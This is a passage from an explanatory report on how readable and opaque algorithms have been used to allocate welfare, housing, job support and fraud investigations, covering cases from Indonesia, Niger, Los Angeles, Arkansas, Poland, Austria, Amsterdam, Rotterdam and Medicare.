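No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked people to choose between a decision tree and a black box for allocating a benefit. The British juries came closest, but none of their scenarios involved welfare. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) describes an online experiment in which people made 20 predictions with help from a model. Some saw charts of how the model used each factor, while others saw nothing of its workings. The researchers also varied whether people could adjust its predictions. The experiment tests whether people will rely on a readable model as a tool, so its findings may not apply to a jobseeker who has lost a place because of a rule.

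Many of the studies told participants that an AI was explainable without showing them an explanation. People who say they value "explainable" AI may be imagining a friendly letter, and might not like a diagram with eight end groups. When Bell and colleagues showed people real trees, many found them confusing. None of the studies told participants that using a tree would lose a few days of work per jobseeker, or asked them to weigh that loss against being able to check their own case.

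The respondents' answers also didn't affect their own benefits, although many of Dong and colleagues' participants were real claimants. People who take surveys for a small fee may not feel what a refused applicant feels, and a rating of 4.6 instead of 4.9 is little help in predicting whether someone will appeal, complain or stop applying.

Hypothetical choices can still be informative. Hannan and colleagues cite a validation study in which choices between pairs of imaginary people came within two percentage points of real behaviour. This supports using surveys to learn whom the public would put first, as in the PROGRESA audit, but it is weaker support for predicting how people will react to decisions about themselves. Researchers in Indonesia and Niger studied those reactions directly by asking households how satisfied they were after a real selection for cash aid.

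An employment agency could use a policy tree in some offices and a black-box model in others to see which one caseworkers follow more often. It could also compare how many refused jobseekers appeal or apply again under each.

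## Recipients and officials: cash aid in Indonesia and Niger, housing in Los Angeles

Villagers in Indonesia and Niger have judged the methods officials had just used to choose which of their neighbours would get money. In Los Angeles, homeless people, caseworkers and officials have argued for years about a score that helps decide who gets housing. In all three places, people's reactions seem to have depended less on whether they could understand a rule than on who had set its criteria and whether the results looked right.

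### Ranking the neighbours in Indonesia

Indonesia's government had already seen people reject its way of choosing recipients. A cash programme that began in 2005 and resumed in 2008 paid about $10 a month to some 19 million households. Officials worked with neighbourhood leaders to list possible recipients, then applied a proxy means test. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) cites World Bank estimates that 45% of the money went to households that were not poor and that the programme missed 47% of the poor. Villagers protested, some village leaders resigned rather than defend the lists, and over 2,000 village officials refused to take part.

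The researchers then worked with the national statistics bureau to compare three methods in 640 neighbourhoods of about 54 households each. The government made a single payment of 30,000 rupiah (about $3, or slightly more than a labourer's daily wage) to a fixed number of households in each. A lottery determined the method:

- In 209 neighbourhoods, the government used a proxy means test. Its staff visited every home and recorded 49 facts, such as the type of roof and whether the family had a motorbike. A formula with different weights in each district turned these facts into a predicted level of consumption, and the households with the lowest predictions were paid.
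- In 214 neighbourhoods, residents ranked each other. A facilitator hung a string across a room, with one end for the poorest households and the other for the best off. The meeting then agreed where on the string to hang a card for each household.
- In 217 neighbourhoods, residents ranked each other in the same way, and staff then applied the formula to the households at the poor end. They checked one and a half times as many households as there were payments.

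The researchers counted an error when a household living on less than about $2 a day per person got nothing, or when a household above that line was paid. The other figures in the table come from a household survey in Central Java province.

| | Proxy means test | Residents' ranking | Ranking, then test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households wrongly paid or left out | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Satisfaction with the selection (1 to 4) | 3.04 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
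| Respondents who said a poor household was missing | 57% | 38% | 59% |
| Households they would add to the list | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Households they would remove | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Residents made slightly more errors than the formula, mostly by selecting households just above the poverty line, but they did at least as well at finding the very poor. In a simulation with payments of about $10 a month, as in the national programme, the share of people in poverty fell from 33.9% to 31.5% with the formula and to 32.0% with the residents' ranking. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

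The difference in satisfaction was much larger. Neighbourhoods that did their own ranking made 60% fewer complaints than those where the government used the formula, and their leaders were 38 percentage points more likely to call the method appropriate. The meetings also cost less, at $65 per neighbourhood compared with $146 for the formula, or $110 compared with $153 if residents' time is included.

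The experiment did not compare a readable rule with a black box. The formula was close to a black box for villagers, few of whom could have worked out a score from 49 facts and local weights, and the residents' ranking had no written rule. The experiment shows that people can prefer their own judgement to a formula they cannot follow, but a formula with three questions might have done better.

### A different idea of poverty

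Under the combined method, residents held the same kind of meeting, but the facilitator told them at the start that the government would check the households they ranked lowest. They were hardly more satisfied than residents in places that used the formula alone, although they put fewer complaints in the comment box. Taking part was therefore not enough to make people satisfied. They may have disliked being overruled, or they may have thought the final list was wrong.

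Alatas and colleagues tested several reasons why residents chose different households from the formula. One was that local leaders might favour their friends. In half of the neighbourhoods that held meetings, only leaders and a few other invited people attended, but the error rate was the same as in the other half. Leaders and their relatives were also less likely to get money when residents did the ranking. Tiredness, however, did make the rankings less accurate. Facilitators brought up households in random order, and residents were more accurate than the formula at the start of a meeting but became less accurate as it went on.

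The main reason seems to be that residents had a different idea of poverty, one that gave more weight to a household's ability to earn. For example, they considered a widowed person's household poorer than others that consumed just as much. Their lists also matched households' ratings of their own welfare more closely than the formula's lists did.

Some of the residents' "errors" were therefore disagreements with the government about whom the programme was for. This limits what an agency can gain by simplifying its formula. Residents who think widows should come first will object to a short tree that predicts consumption, perhaps more strongly because they can see that it leaves out widowhood. The government could instead ask residents what makes a household poor and learn a rule that predicts their rankings, but the experiment did not test this.

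### Niger: a slight preference for formulas

Premand and Schnitzer (2021), in *Efficiency, Legitimacy, and Impacts of Targeting Methods*, report a similar experiment within Niger's national cash programme, with a different result. They randomly assigned villages to selection by the community, a proxy means test or a formula designed to find households short of food. They found that local people considered all the methods legitimate but slightly preferred the formulas. The methods differed little on several measures of welfare, but the programme improved food security most among households chosen by the proxy means test.

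The difference is most likely because community selection in Niger had problems that the Indonesian researchers did not find. Premand and Schnitzer found manipulation and gaps in committee members' knowledge of other households, although comparing the choices of several committees reduced the risk. A villager who suspects a committee of favouring its friends has good reason to prefer a formula, even one that nobody in the village understands.

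The size of the benefit may also matter. The Indonesian payment was worth about a day's wage, so residents had little to gain by cheating or to lose if their neighbours ranked them as richer than they were. A place on a national cash programme is presumably worth much more, and people could be less willing to let their neighbours decide who gets one. If so, the Indonesian results probably overstate how popular community selection would be for a large benefit. Indonesians had also seen a proxy means test go wrong nationally, which may have made them more suspicious of formulas.

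Karlan and Thuysbaert warn in *Targeting Ultra Poor Households in Honduras and Peru* that proxy means tests typically lack transparency and could therefore attract accusations of favouritism or incompetence. The protests in Indonesia fit this warning, but the experiment in Niger shows that people can accept an opaque formula when the alternative is trusting a committee. An agency that wants to know whether a readable rule would be more acceptable therefore needs to ask what claimants would compare it with.

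In Niger, the differences between the methods were small compared with the number of poor people left out because the programme had too little money. Los Angeles has the same problem with housing.

### A score that anyone could read

In 2024 Los Angeles had about 75,000 homeless people and 22,266 units of permanent housing for them, most of which were already occupied. Since 2012 the US housing department has required communities that receive its funding to assess homeless people in a standard way and give priority to the most vulnerable. Los Angeles used the Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT), a survey developed by the consultancy OrgCode. Its 35 questions cover topics such as hospital visits, debts and drug use. Staff add up points for the answers to get a score from 0 to 17.

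Under the city's policy, as described in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020), people who scored 12 or more were supposed to get permanent supportive housing, which combines an affordable home with health care and other services. Those who scored 8 to 11 could get either that or short-term help with rent, and those who scored 7 or less were supposed to get the help with rent. Anyone with the survey and these cutoffs could work out what they should receive.

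More than 60% of the people surveyed scored high enough to get priority for supportive housing, but only 8% got it within a year because there were not enough homes. Officials also disregarded a score when a caseworker thought the score misrepresented the client's situation. So although the rule was readable, people could not tell from it whether they would get housing.

Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* that neither the survey's points nor its cut-offs were based on data about how housing affects people. In December 2020 OrgCode itself told communities to phase out the survey. By then, researchers in Los Angeles had begun a three-year project to revise it, described in CESTTRR's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement*.

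They first tested whether the score measured vulnerability. They linked 71,747 completed surveys to county records for the next two years and looked for adverse events such as a hospital stay, a jail booking or death. In pairs of people where only one had suffered such an event, that person had the higher VI-SPDAT score 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

To measure racial bias, they looked only at people who had suffered an adverse event and calculated how far the score had underestimated their risk:

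missed risk = E[ 1 − p | Y = 1 ]

Here p is the score's implied probability of an adverse event, and Y = 1 means the event happened. The missed risk was 54% for white people, 5.9 percentage points higher for Black people and 3.2 points higher for Latinos, so vulnerable Black people and Latinos were more likely to be passed over.

Nobody could have found this bias by reading the survey, because none of its questions asks about race. The bias may come partly from how people answer, since someone who distrusts officials may deny using drugs or having been in a mental health crisis, and will then get a lower score. When the researchers surveyed 45 service providers in 2020, 6% said the survey worked very well for Black clients, and 13% said so for white clients. Over two-thirds said the sensitivity of the questions was a serious problem.

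### Nine questions or nineteen

The project set up a community advisory board of about 20 people. Almost three-quarters had been homeless, and many worked in homeless services. A second group represented public agencies and funders. Both groups helped decide what the new score should predict, and settled on the adverse events. This choice shaped the whole tool but has weaknesses. The county's records miss people who never reach a public hospital, and a jail booking depends on policing as well as on a person's vulnerability.

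The researchers then used a statistical method to choose questions and points. The table shows how often each version was right about a pair of people.

| Version | Information used | Right about a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Original VI-SPDAT | Survey answers | 54% |
| New points, chosen for accuracy alone | Survey answers | 64% |
| New points, adjusted to reduce racial gaps | Survey answers | 60% |
| Random forest | About 100 facts, including county records | 83% |

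The adjustment reduced the racial gaps in missed risk to less than one percentage point but lowered accuracy by four points. It needed only nine questions. The community groups thought nine was too few and left out important subjects, so the researchers restored other questions, bringing the total to 19. According to the project's report, the extra questions made no meaningful difference to accuracy or to the racial gaps.

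Those ten questions suggest that a shorter rule is not always easier to accept. Nine questions were enough by the researchers' measures, but the community groups wanted the survey to cover more of the hardships homeless people face. Flemish jobseekers might also object to a tree with only three questions, none about their health or children, even if that information would not improve the predictions.

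The advisory board also rewrote most of the questions to make them clearer and less distressing, and voted to choose between versions. Under the new instructions, staff should not use the survey at a first meeting, and should check how the person is feeling after difficult questions. Some questions now come with an assurance that a "yes" will not lead to punishment.

Anyone can read the new score sheet and question it. A person gets five points if the police held them for more than 24 hours in the past six months, three if they have been without a stable home for over three months, and one for an overnight stay in hospital. Detention probably counts for five times as much as a hospital stay because the score predicts jail bookings, among other things, and people who have recently been detained are more likely to be booked again. A community that considers this unfair could change the points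 or leave jail bookings out of the outcome that the score predicts.

In a pilot study, 18 case managers tried the survey with 49 clients. Nearly all the clients were comfortable with the process, and 90% thought it gave a good picture of their experience of homelessness. Among those who remembered taking the old survey, 55% said the new one was better. These results are better evidence about the interview than about the score. The clients were paid to take part, the researchers did not keep their answers, and the pilot did not affect anyone's housing.

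### What the score decides now

The project's researchers insisted that a vulnerability score is not an allocation rule. They recommended giving priority for supportive housing to people with 17 points or more, about 5% of those surveyed in the past, but advised against making everyone else ineligible. In the historical data, 45% of the people who met this cut-off were Black, a larger share than under any cut-off they tried on the old score. But of the people who had actually received supportive housing, 51% were Black and 14% had no score, so officials were evidently using other information.

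According to *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025), the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA), which coordinates the system, now uses the score to help determine whether someone is eligible for housing, and no longer to rank people. In July 2024, LAHSA took over matching people to supportive housing from staff in the county's eight service areas. The paper describes the move to the revised survey as still under way.

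The score therefore has less influence than it once did. This may well improve decisions, since the score was barely better than chance and should not have been used to rank anyone. But clients' scores now tell them less about their prospects of getting a home, because more depends on the judgement of the people who match them to homes.

### Records instead of answers

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, instead replaced the survey with the Allegheny Housing Assessment, a predictive model that uses government administrative records. The Los Angeles study suggests why a county might do this, since its random forest got 83% of pairs right, compared with 60% for the revised survey. This gap is much larger than the one between the tree and the black box in the Flemish study, but most of it probably comes from the extra information rather than the more complex model. A short tree using county records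 might also beat the revised survey by a wide margin.

With a records-based model, clients also do not have to describe their worst experiences to a stranger, and neither they nor their caseworkers can inflate the answers. But the county cannot score people well if it has few records on them. The Los Angeles forest may also look more accurate than it is, because it used past contact with county services to predict events that the county recorded. Vulnerable people who avoid public hospitals would appear safe in both the predictions and the recorded outcomes.

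Better predictions may not close racial gaps in housing either. The Los Angeles project's report points out that groups can have different average scores even when a tool is unbiased, and that a single cut-off will then select different shares of each group. Eligibility rules also affect who gets homes, because many are reserved for particular people, such as veterans. To find out whether a new model has made its system fairer, a county should therefore compare both the scores and who got homes before and after the change.

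### Choosing between trees

Vayanos and colleagues also designed trees for allocating housing, using records on 22,165 homeless adults from 16 American communities. The trees group people by their survey answers and assign each group probabilities of receiving supportive housing, short-term help with rent or only other services. Two people in the same group could get different results, as in a lottery. Unlike the old cut-offs, the trees had to stay within the number of places available.

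They measured readability by counting a tree's branching points and the different characteristics it uses, treating trees with fewer of each as more readable. They also estimated how many people would still be housed after a year, and used 14 measures of fairness, such as the results for each racial group. The readability counts are easy to calculate, but they may not match how well people understand a tree, given how many participants misread the trees in Bell and colleagues' experiments.

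Officials may find it hard to say exactly how much effectiveness they would give up for a simpler tree. It is easier to show them two trees and ask which they prefer. The method assumes that an official values a tree by a weighted sum of its qualities, and uses each answer to narrow down the possible weights.

Suppose the trees differ only in effectiveness and simplicity, each scored from 0 to 1, and the two weights add up to 1.

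| Tree | Effectiveness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.75 |

An official who prefers B to C must put a weight of less than 0.64 on effectiveness. If they also prefer B to A, the weight must be more than 0.43. B is also better than D for any weight between these limits, so there is no need to ask about D. With many trees and 17 qualities, the computer looks for the questions that will narrow the range of weights most usefully. It then recommends the tree whose largest possible loss compared with the official's true favourite is smallest, given the weights still possible.

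Vayanos and colleagues tested this on 25 trees with up to three levels of questions, using 50 simulated officials with randomly chosen weights. After an official had answered seven questions, the method always found their favourite tree if the answers were consistent. If the answers were sometimes inconsistent, it found one of their top six. They planned to put the questions to officials at LAHSA later.

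The simulation therefore shows that the method works efficiently, but not what real officials want. The weights were random and 14 of the 17 qualities concerned fairness, so the average simulated official gave readability only 12% of the weight and effectiveness 6%. A real official might care far more about housing people. The method also leaves out the people who would live under the rule, though an agency could ask its clients the same questions.

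### What thirteen officials thought

Johnston and colleagues interviewed 13 policymakers, who advise LAHSA or represent its leading service providers, about a more complex system, using Tang and colleagues' model as an example. The model estimates how each kind of help would affect a person's chance of staying out of homelessness. It then places the person in a queue for supportive housing, short-term help with rent or other services, taking account of how scarce each one is. Each queue serves people in order of arrival.

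The researchers estimated that this would have led to about 300 more people leaving homelessness than the historical allocation did, an increase of two percentage points. They showed officials one version that gave racial groups equal access to supportive housing and another that gave them equal outcomes. An agency generally cannot achieve both. In Los Angeles, Black and white people received housing at similar rates, but Black people returned to homelessness about twice as often. Housing both groups at the same rate would leave that gap in place, and closing it might require different rates.

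Before the interview, two of the officials were positive about using AI to match people to housing, ten had mixed feelings and one was opposed. Afterwards five were positive, seven had mixed feelings and one was still opposed. Many thought that AI could reduce the workload of exhausted caseworkers, speed up the process and remove some human bias. Most wanted a person to keep making the decisions, with AI as one source of advice.

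This support is weaker than it may seem because the interviewer, an AI expert, presented the model's benefits without explaining in detail how it worked. The officials were therefore reacting to promised results. They were not asked to choose between this model and a tree that they could read but that might house slightly fewer people.

The officials' main fear was bad data. They called the records on homeless people "horrible" and "really crappy". Caseworkers forget to update files, agencies follow different practices, and nobody consistently checks whether people did well in the homes they got. Some officials suspected that clients and caseworkers exaggerate survey answers to get higher scores. Several worried that a model trained on these records would repeat past racism. A readable rule learned from them would have the same problem, although officials might spot some of the errors.

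They also doubted that any model could reflect how the system really works. Homes differ in quality and location, people have preferences, and many homes are open only to certain groups. One official said staff had to comply when a politician asked them to house a particular person, whatever their score. Another thought rushed caseworkers might come to treat a model's suggestion as a rule. The official who opposed the idea feared it would damage the human connection the work depends on.

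The officials disagreed about equity. One preferred equal access to housing, because a model designed for equal outcomes would learn from years when some groups had received little. Another said equal shares might be the wrong goal, because not everyone needs supportive housing.

### What clients are not told

A queue would make it possible to tell people their place in line and estimate their wait. Many of the officials were uneasy about this. The system already withholds some information from clients to protect them, manage their expectations or stop them from gaming the process. One official feared people would stop engaging with the government if they knew they might wait ten years. Another thought someone near the front of the queue might stop seeing their mental health worker. A third pointed out that a wrong estimate would break clients' trust.

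These reasons are unrelated to the model's complexity, so they would apply equally to a readable tree. But most of them concern waiting times, and an agency could publish the rule that assigns people to queues without promising anyone a date. Clients could then check whether they were in the right queue, even without knowing how long they would wait.

Only two of the 13 officials had been homeless themselves. One official thought it somewhat dangerous to tell clients their place in the queue, but admitted that a homeless person would want to know when housing might come.

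## Systems that were challenged: Arkansas, Poland, Austria and Amsterdam

Arkansas, Poland, Austria and Amsterdam each built a system around a model that a careful reader could in principle understand. None of the four systems remains in use. Those in Arkansas, Poland and Austria helped decide how much support people got, while Amsterdam's only chose which benefit applications to investigate.

| | Model | Who could read it | How it ended |
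|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | Fixed rules that sorted people into 23 groups | Its designers, and later the patients' lawyers | A state court struck it down in 2018 |
| Poland | Points for the answers to 24 questions | Officials, until campaigners won access in court | The Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it in 2018 |
| Austria | A sum of weights for about ten kinds of fact | Anyone, for the versions that were published | A regulator banned it in 2020, and a court cleared it in 2025, too late |
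| Amsterdam | A sum of 15 curves, one for each fact | The city's staff and outside reviewers | The city dropped it after a pilot in 2023 |

### Arkansas: home care by group

In Arkansas, Medicaid pays carers to help disabled and elderly people wash, dress and eat at home. Until January 2016, a nurse visited each person and judged how many hours of help to approve. The state's Department of Human Services then replaced that judgement with Resource Utilization Groups, a method that academics had designed to classify patients by the amount of care they typically need. The nurse still asked almost 300 questions, but software used about 60 of the answers to put the person in one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours.

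The method works much like a large decision tree. It checks for the most serious conditions first, then divides people by how much help they need with daily tasks. Someone with the manual could slowly work out a patient's group by hand, but even a perfectly balanced tree needs five levels of yes-or-no questions to produce 23 groups, and this one drew on 60 facts. In practice, patients received a number that the nurses could not explain. The Verge reported in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved.

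Lawyers from Legal Aid of Arkansas sued in federal and state courts on behalf of patients. In the federal case, a judge found that the state's letters did not adequately explain the cuts. The litigation also revealed that the company that supplied the software had used a version of the rules that left out problems caused by diabetes, and had coded cerebral palsy wrongly. The cerebral palsy error affected hundreds of people, most of whom got fewer hours than the rules entitled them to.

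These errors were in the software, and the written rules were correct. Because the rules were readable, outsiders could check the software against them, which made the mistakes easier to prove than they would have been with a forest of hundreds of trees. But it took a lawsuit for anyone outside the department to get the rules.

The state case was about public notice. Arkansas law requires an agency to tell the public about a new rule and invite comments before adopting it. Judge Wendell Griffen found that the department had not properly told people that a formula would replace the nurses' discretion. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary block on the method in 2017, and Griffen struck it down in 2018. When the department tried to bring the method back through an emergency procedure, he blocked that too. Arkansas moved to a different way of setting hours in 2019.

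The ruling would have applied equally to a three-question tree introduced without proper notice. But proper notice might not have helped patients much, because a member of the public could hardly have guessed that adopting "Resource Utilization Groups" would mean 24 fewer hours a week for Dobbs. To comment usefully, patients would have needed worked examples of people like themselves under the old method and the new one.

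### Poland: points that the ministry kept to itself

In 2014 Poland began sorting unemployed people into three profiles. A job centre clerk went through 24 questions on a computer, on topics such as the person's age, sex, education, disability and willingness to look for work. The software scored each answer and used the totals to measure how far the person was from the labour market and how ready they were to return to it. People in the second profile could get most kinds of help. Those in the third profile, about a third of the unemployed, could get very little.

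The arithmetic was simple, but the ministry would not disclose the points. It feared, with some basis, that jobseekers would shape their answers to get a better profile, since nobody can check what they say about their own motivation. But because the points were secret, jobseekers in the third profile could not tell which answer had put them there and had no proper way to appeal. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, asked for the scoring, and in 2016 an administrative court ruled in its favour.

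Clerks could change a profile, but Panoptykon found that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. It seems more likely that they were short of time or unwilling to justify a change than that they agreed with the computer nearly every time. Under the CJEU's later SCHUFA ruling, such a profile could well count as an automated decision.

Poland's Commissioner for Human Rights took the system to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled against it in June 2018 on a fairly narrow ground. Under the Polish constitution, the state may require people to provide personal information only if a statute says so. Parliament had created the profiles by statute, but a ministerial regulation listed the data to be collected. The government could probably have met the objection by moving the list into the statute, but it abolished profiling in 2019. By then, many job centres had told the state's auditors that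 they found it of little use.

The court decided the case on the system's legal basis, not on the secrecy or fairness of the points. The system would still have failed if the ministry had published the points. A black-box model would have met this objection if parliament had listed its inputs in the statute.

### Austria: a published weight for being a woman

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began work in 2016 on a model to forecast jobseekers' chances of finding work. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of the country's highest administrative court, lists the facts it used: age group, sex, country group, education, health impairments, care duties, occupation, previous career, the local labour market and the length of time registered with the service. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each fact and turns the total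 into a probability:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

In 2018 the consultants who built the Austrian system published a description that included the weights for a few of its many versions. In one version, the total starts at 0.10 and falls by 0.14 for women, by 0.70 for people aged 50 or over, by 0.67 for people with a health impairment and by 0.15 for care duties, which count only for women. The table applies these weights to people who are identical in every other respect.

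| Jobseeker | Total | Chance of enough work |
|---|---|---|
| Man under 30 | 0.10 | 52% |
| Woman under 30 | −0.04 | 49% |
| Woman under 30 with care duties | −0.19 | 45% |
| Man aged 50 or over | −0.60 | 35% |
| Woman aged 50 or over | −0.74 | 32% |
| Woman aged 50 or over with a health impairment | −1.41 | 20% |

Jobseekers with at least a 66% chance of working 90 days in the next seven months went into the high group. Those with less than a 25% chance of working 180 days in the next two years went into the low group, and everyone else went into the middle group. The service planned to give the middle group the most support.

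A lower score could therefore help or harm a woman. A man with a total of 0.70 has a 67% chance and goes into the high group. A woman with the same record has a total of 0.56 and a 64% chance, so she would go into the middle group and probably get more help. Near the lower limit, a similar deduction could move her from the middle group to the low group. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, an article on a marketing news site, reports that people in the low group could use 90% to 95% of the support measures but could not get expensive specialist training.

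The published weights showed a deduction for women, which caused a public row. The service replied that the weights described the labour market as it was, including employers' prejudices. That defends using the weights to forecast employment, but not to allocate support, because the model did not estimate how much a course would help anyone. The service assumed that support most helped people with middling job prospects. In the Flemish study, the people who gained most from training had worse prospects than average without it, although many people in Austria's low group were probably further from work than those people were.

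The country's data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, effective January 2021, when advisers would have had to start using it. The authority argued that the law governing the employment service set out general goals and did not authorise this kind of profiling. It also argued that the score amounted to an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, because overworked advisers might adopt it without further thought. It did not cite the weight for sex as a ground for the ban.

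The Federal Administrative Court sided with the employment service in December 2020, and the authority appealed. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof waited for the CJEU's SCHUFA judgment and ruled two weeks later, in December 2023. It accepted the legal basis, reasoning that advising jobseekers is a service and not an exercise of official power, so the stricter Austrian test for public authorities did not apply. Under the GDPR, a law need not describe each use of data if it clearly sets out the task that the data serve. Austria's statute, unlike Poland's, also listed in detail which data the service could process.

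But the court annulled the earlier ruling, and the lower court had to reconsider whether the score was itself a decision. In September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the employment service. According to PPC Land, the judges found that advisers had real authority. They interviewed every jobseeker, could correct the score and were sometimes obliged to, and the software could not overwrite their corrections. The service also tracked how often advisers changed scores, so that managers could step in if an adviser always accepted them.

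The model's readability played a small part in this. Advisers could see a detailed explanation of each classification and ask a colleague in their office to check whether it was plausible. They also knew what the model left out. It recorded only three levels of education, and the Verwaltungsgerichtshof notes that it ignored motivation, debts, addiction and housing. Knowing about such gaps gives an adviser a reason to overrule the score. An agency could list the same gaps for a black box, but an adviser would find it harder to tell how much each one mattered.

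The judges relied on instructions, training and controls. The system had run only as a voluntary pilot, so nobody knows whether advisers under pressure would have overruled it more often than Polish clerks did.

Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the court did not allow an ordinary appeal, although the authority could still try an extraordinary one. The ruling made little practical difference because, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, a news agency report, the ban had already forced the employment service to delete everything it had developed, at a loss of about €2.5 million. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said it would not revive the project, and that today one would probably use AI instead of regression. A new AI model could be much harder to interpret than the old one.

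### Amsterdam: a careful model for a contested purpose

Amsterdam's Smart Check was meant to flag welfare applications that might contain errors or fraud, so that the city could investigate them before deciding on the benefit. An applicant who is wrongly investigated has to prove their honesty to an official who already has doubts, which is a different harm from missing out on help by wrongly losing a training place.

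Amsterdam had good reason to be careful, because Dutch tax officials had wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of an algorithm. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that the city spent roughly €500,000 on Smart Check, had outside experts review it, and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and the number of addresses on file, but not their sex or nationality.

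Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns a separate curve for each fact and adds up the results:

total = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Here b is a constant, x₁ might be the applicant's assets, and f₁ is the curve that converts assets into points. A reviewer can plot each curve and see, for example, whether the score rises with the number of past addresses. This is harder to read than a tree with three questions, but the reviewer can still see the whole calculation.

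The developers tested the first version for bias and found that it wrongly flagged immigrants more often than Dutch citizens. They gave some past cases more weight in the training data, which almost eliminated the difference. The city then ran the model on real applications for three months in 2023. This time, it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with problems.

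The city could not have seen this in the model's curves, because the model used neither nationality nor sex. It found the problem by counting wrong flags in each group, as it would have done with a black box. New applicants probably differed from the people in the old records, so a correction that balanced the groups in the records did not balance them in the pilot. Some of the change may also have been due to chance, since a three-month pilot yields few wrong flags per group.

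The city had also consulted its Participation Council, a committee that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. The council opposed the project because its members objected to treating applicants as suspects and wanted the city to focus on helping people. A more accurate or more readable model would not have resolved their objection to the project's purpose.

The city ended the project in November 2023. The error rates were decisive, since the council's earlier objections had not stopped the pilot. The council's opposition probably also made the project harder to rescue. A city can ask for another year to improve a popular service that fails a test, but Smart Check had few supporters among the people it would have affected.

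### Rotterdam: five hundred trees

Rotterdam used a far more complex model for a similar purpose, to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model, its code and its training data after almost two years of requests and negotiations. No other city among the dozens it contacted gave it that much access.

Rotterdam's model used 315 facts about each person, including caseworkers' comments on their appearance. It consisted of 500 decision trees of up to nine questions each, with every tree correcting the mistakes of those before it. A reader would have to follow as many as 4,500 questions to work out one score. A tree could combine age, language and neighbourhood, so the effect of any one fact depended on the others. Smart Check's model is also built from small trees, but each uses only one fact, or occasionally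 two, so they add up to curves that people can look at.

| | Amsterdam | Rotterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Who faced investigation | New applicants | Existing recipients |
| Facts used | 15 | 315 |
| Sex as an input | No | Yes |
| Period of use | Three-month pilot in 2023 | 2017 to 2021 |
| Performance | No better than caseworkers | 50% better than random selection |

Rotterdam's figure of 50% better than random checks could still mean that most investigations found no breach of the rules. If random checks found breaches in 20 cases out of 100, for example, the model would find 30, and the other 70 people would be investigated for nothing. Some investigations involved home visits in which officials reportedly counted toothbrushes. The model's training data also included honest mistakes as well as deliberate fraud.

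The journalists showed that outsiders can examine a black box if they have the files. They made two copies of the data, identical except that everyone was a man in one and a woman in the other, so any difference in scores had to come from sex. They tested other characteristics the same way and found that being a woman, being a parent, being young and speaking poor Dutch all raised the score. They could not check whether these groups broke the rules more often, because the city withheld that information on privacy grounds. The data also came from past investigations and did not represent all recipients.

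The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers it indirect discrimination by origin to select people as high risk based on their language. The Flemish tree gave jobseekers over 28 who spoke no Dutch a place on a course, whereas in Rotterdam speaking Dutch badly made an investigation more likely. Whether people can accept a variable therefore depends a good deal on what happens to those it selects.

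Rotterdam paused the model in 2021, two years before the journalists published their findings. The city told them that internal checks had revealed bias it could not remove. The code included a script to test whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

An interpretable model might not have prevented all this. In *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) studied the Rotterdam system with methods that engineers use to analyse accidents. This involves examining the whole organisation around a machine for states that could lead to harm, and identifying safeguards that would prevent them. They found five types of hazard and concluded that several major ones would have remained even if the model had been interpretable.

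The city had chosen many of the past cases on experts' hunches, so certain groups were probably overrepresented in the data before any model was trained on it. In 2021 the local Court of Audit found that nobody had clear responsibility for the whole system, and that the city told recipients too little about it. The model led to 22% of fraud investigations in 2019, although it never officially left the pilot stage. A short tree would not have changed the records or the gap in responsibility, but someone reading it might have spotted the question about language sooner.

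Amsterdam's example supports Buszydlik and colleagues, because the city used an interpretable model and its project still failed. But its failure did less harm than Rotterdam's, because Amsterdam discovered its problems within three months, while Rotterdam ran its model for about four years. Amsterdam's decision to test the model openly and set conditions for continuing probably explains more of that difference than the type of model does.

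### Medicare: a lawsuit for the records

The US dispute over Medicare, the public health insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, is still at the stage of finding out how the system works. Since January 2026, a pilot called WISeR has required advance approval for 13 medical services in six states, such as certain injections for back pain. Private companies use AI to assess the requests, and a human clinician must review every refusal.

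The digital rights group EFF sued the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, on 25 March over a records request it had made in January. EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2026) relies on the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles people to see government records. Such a lawsuit can force the agency to release documents, but it cannot stop the programme or overturn a refusal.

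EFF published about 1,000 pages of records from the lawsuit in September. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced more than 800 more on 27 October in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*. The records include the companies' contracts, internal status reports and complaints from doctors. One request for treatment went unanswered for 83 days, although CMS says companies should reply within 72 hours. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them refused more than it approved.

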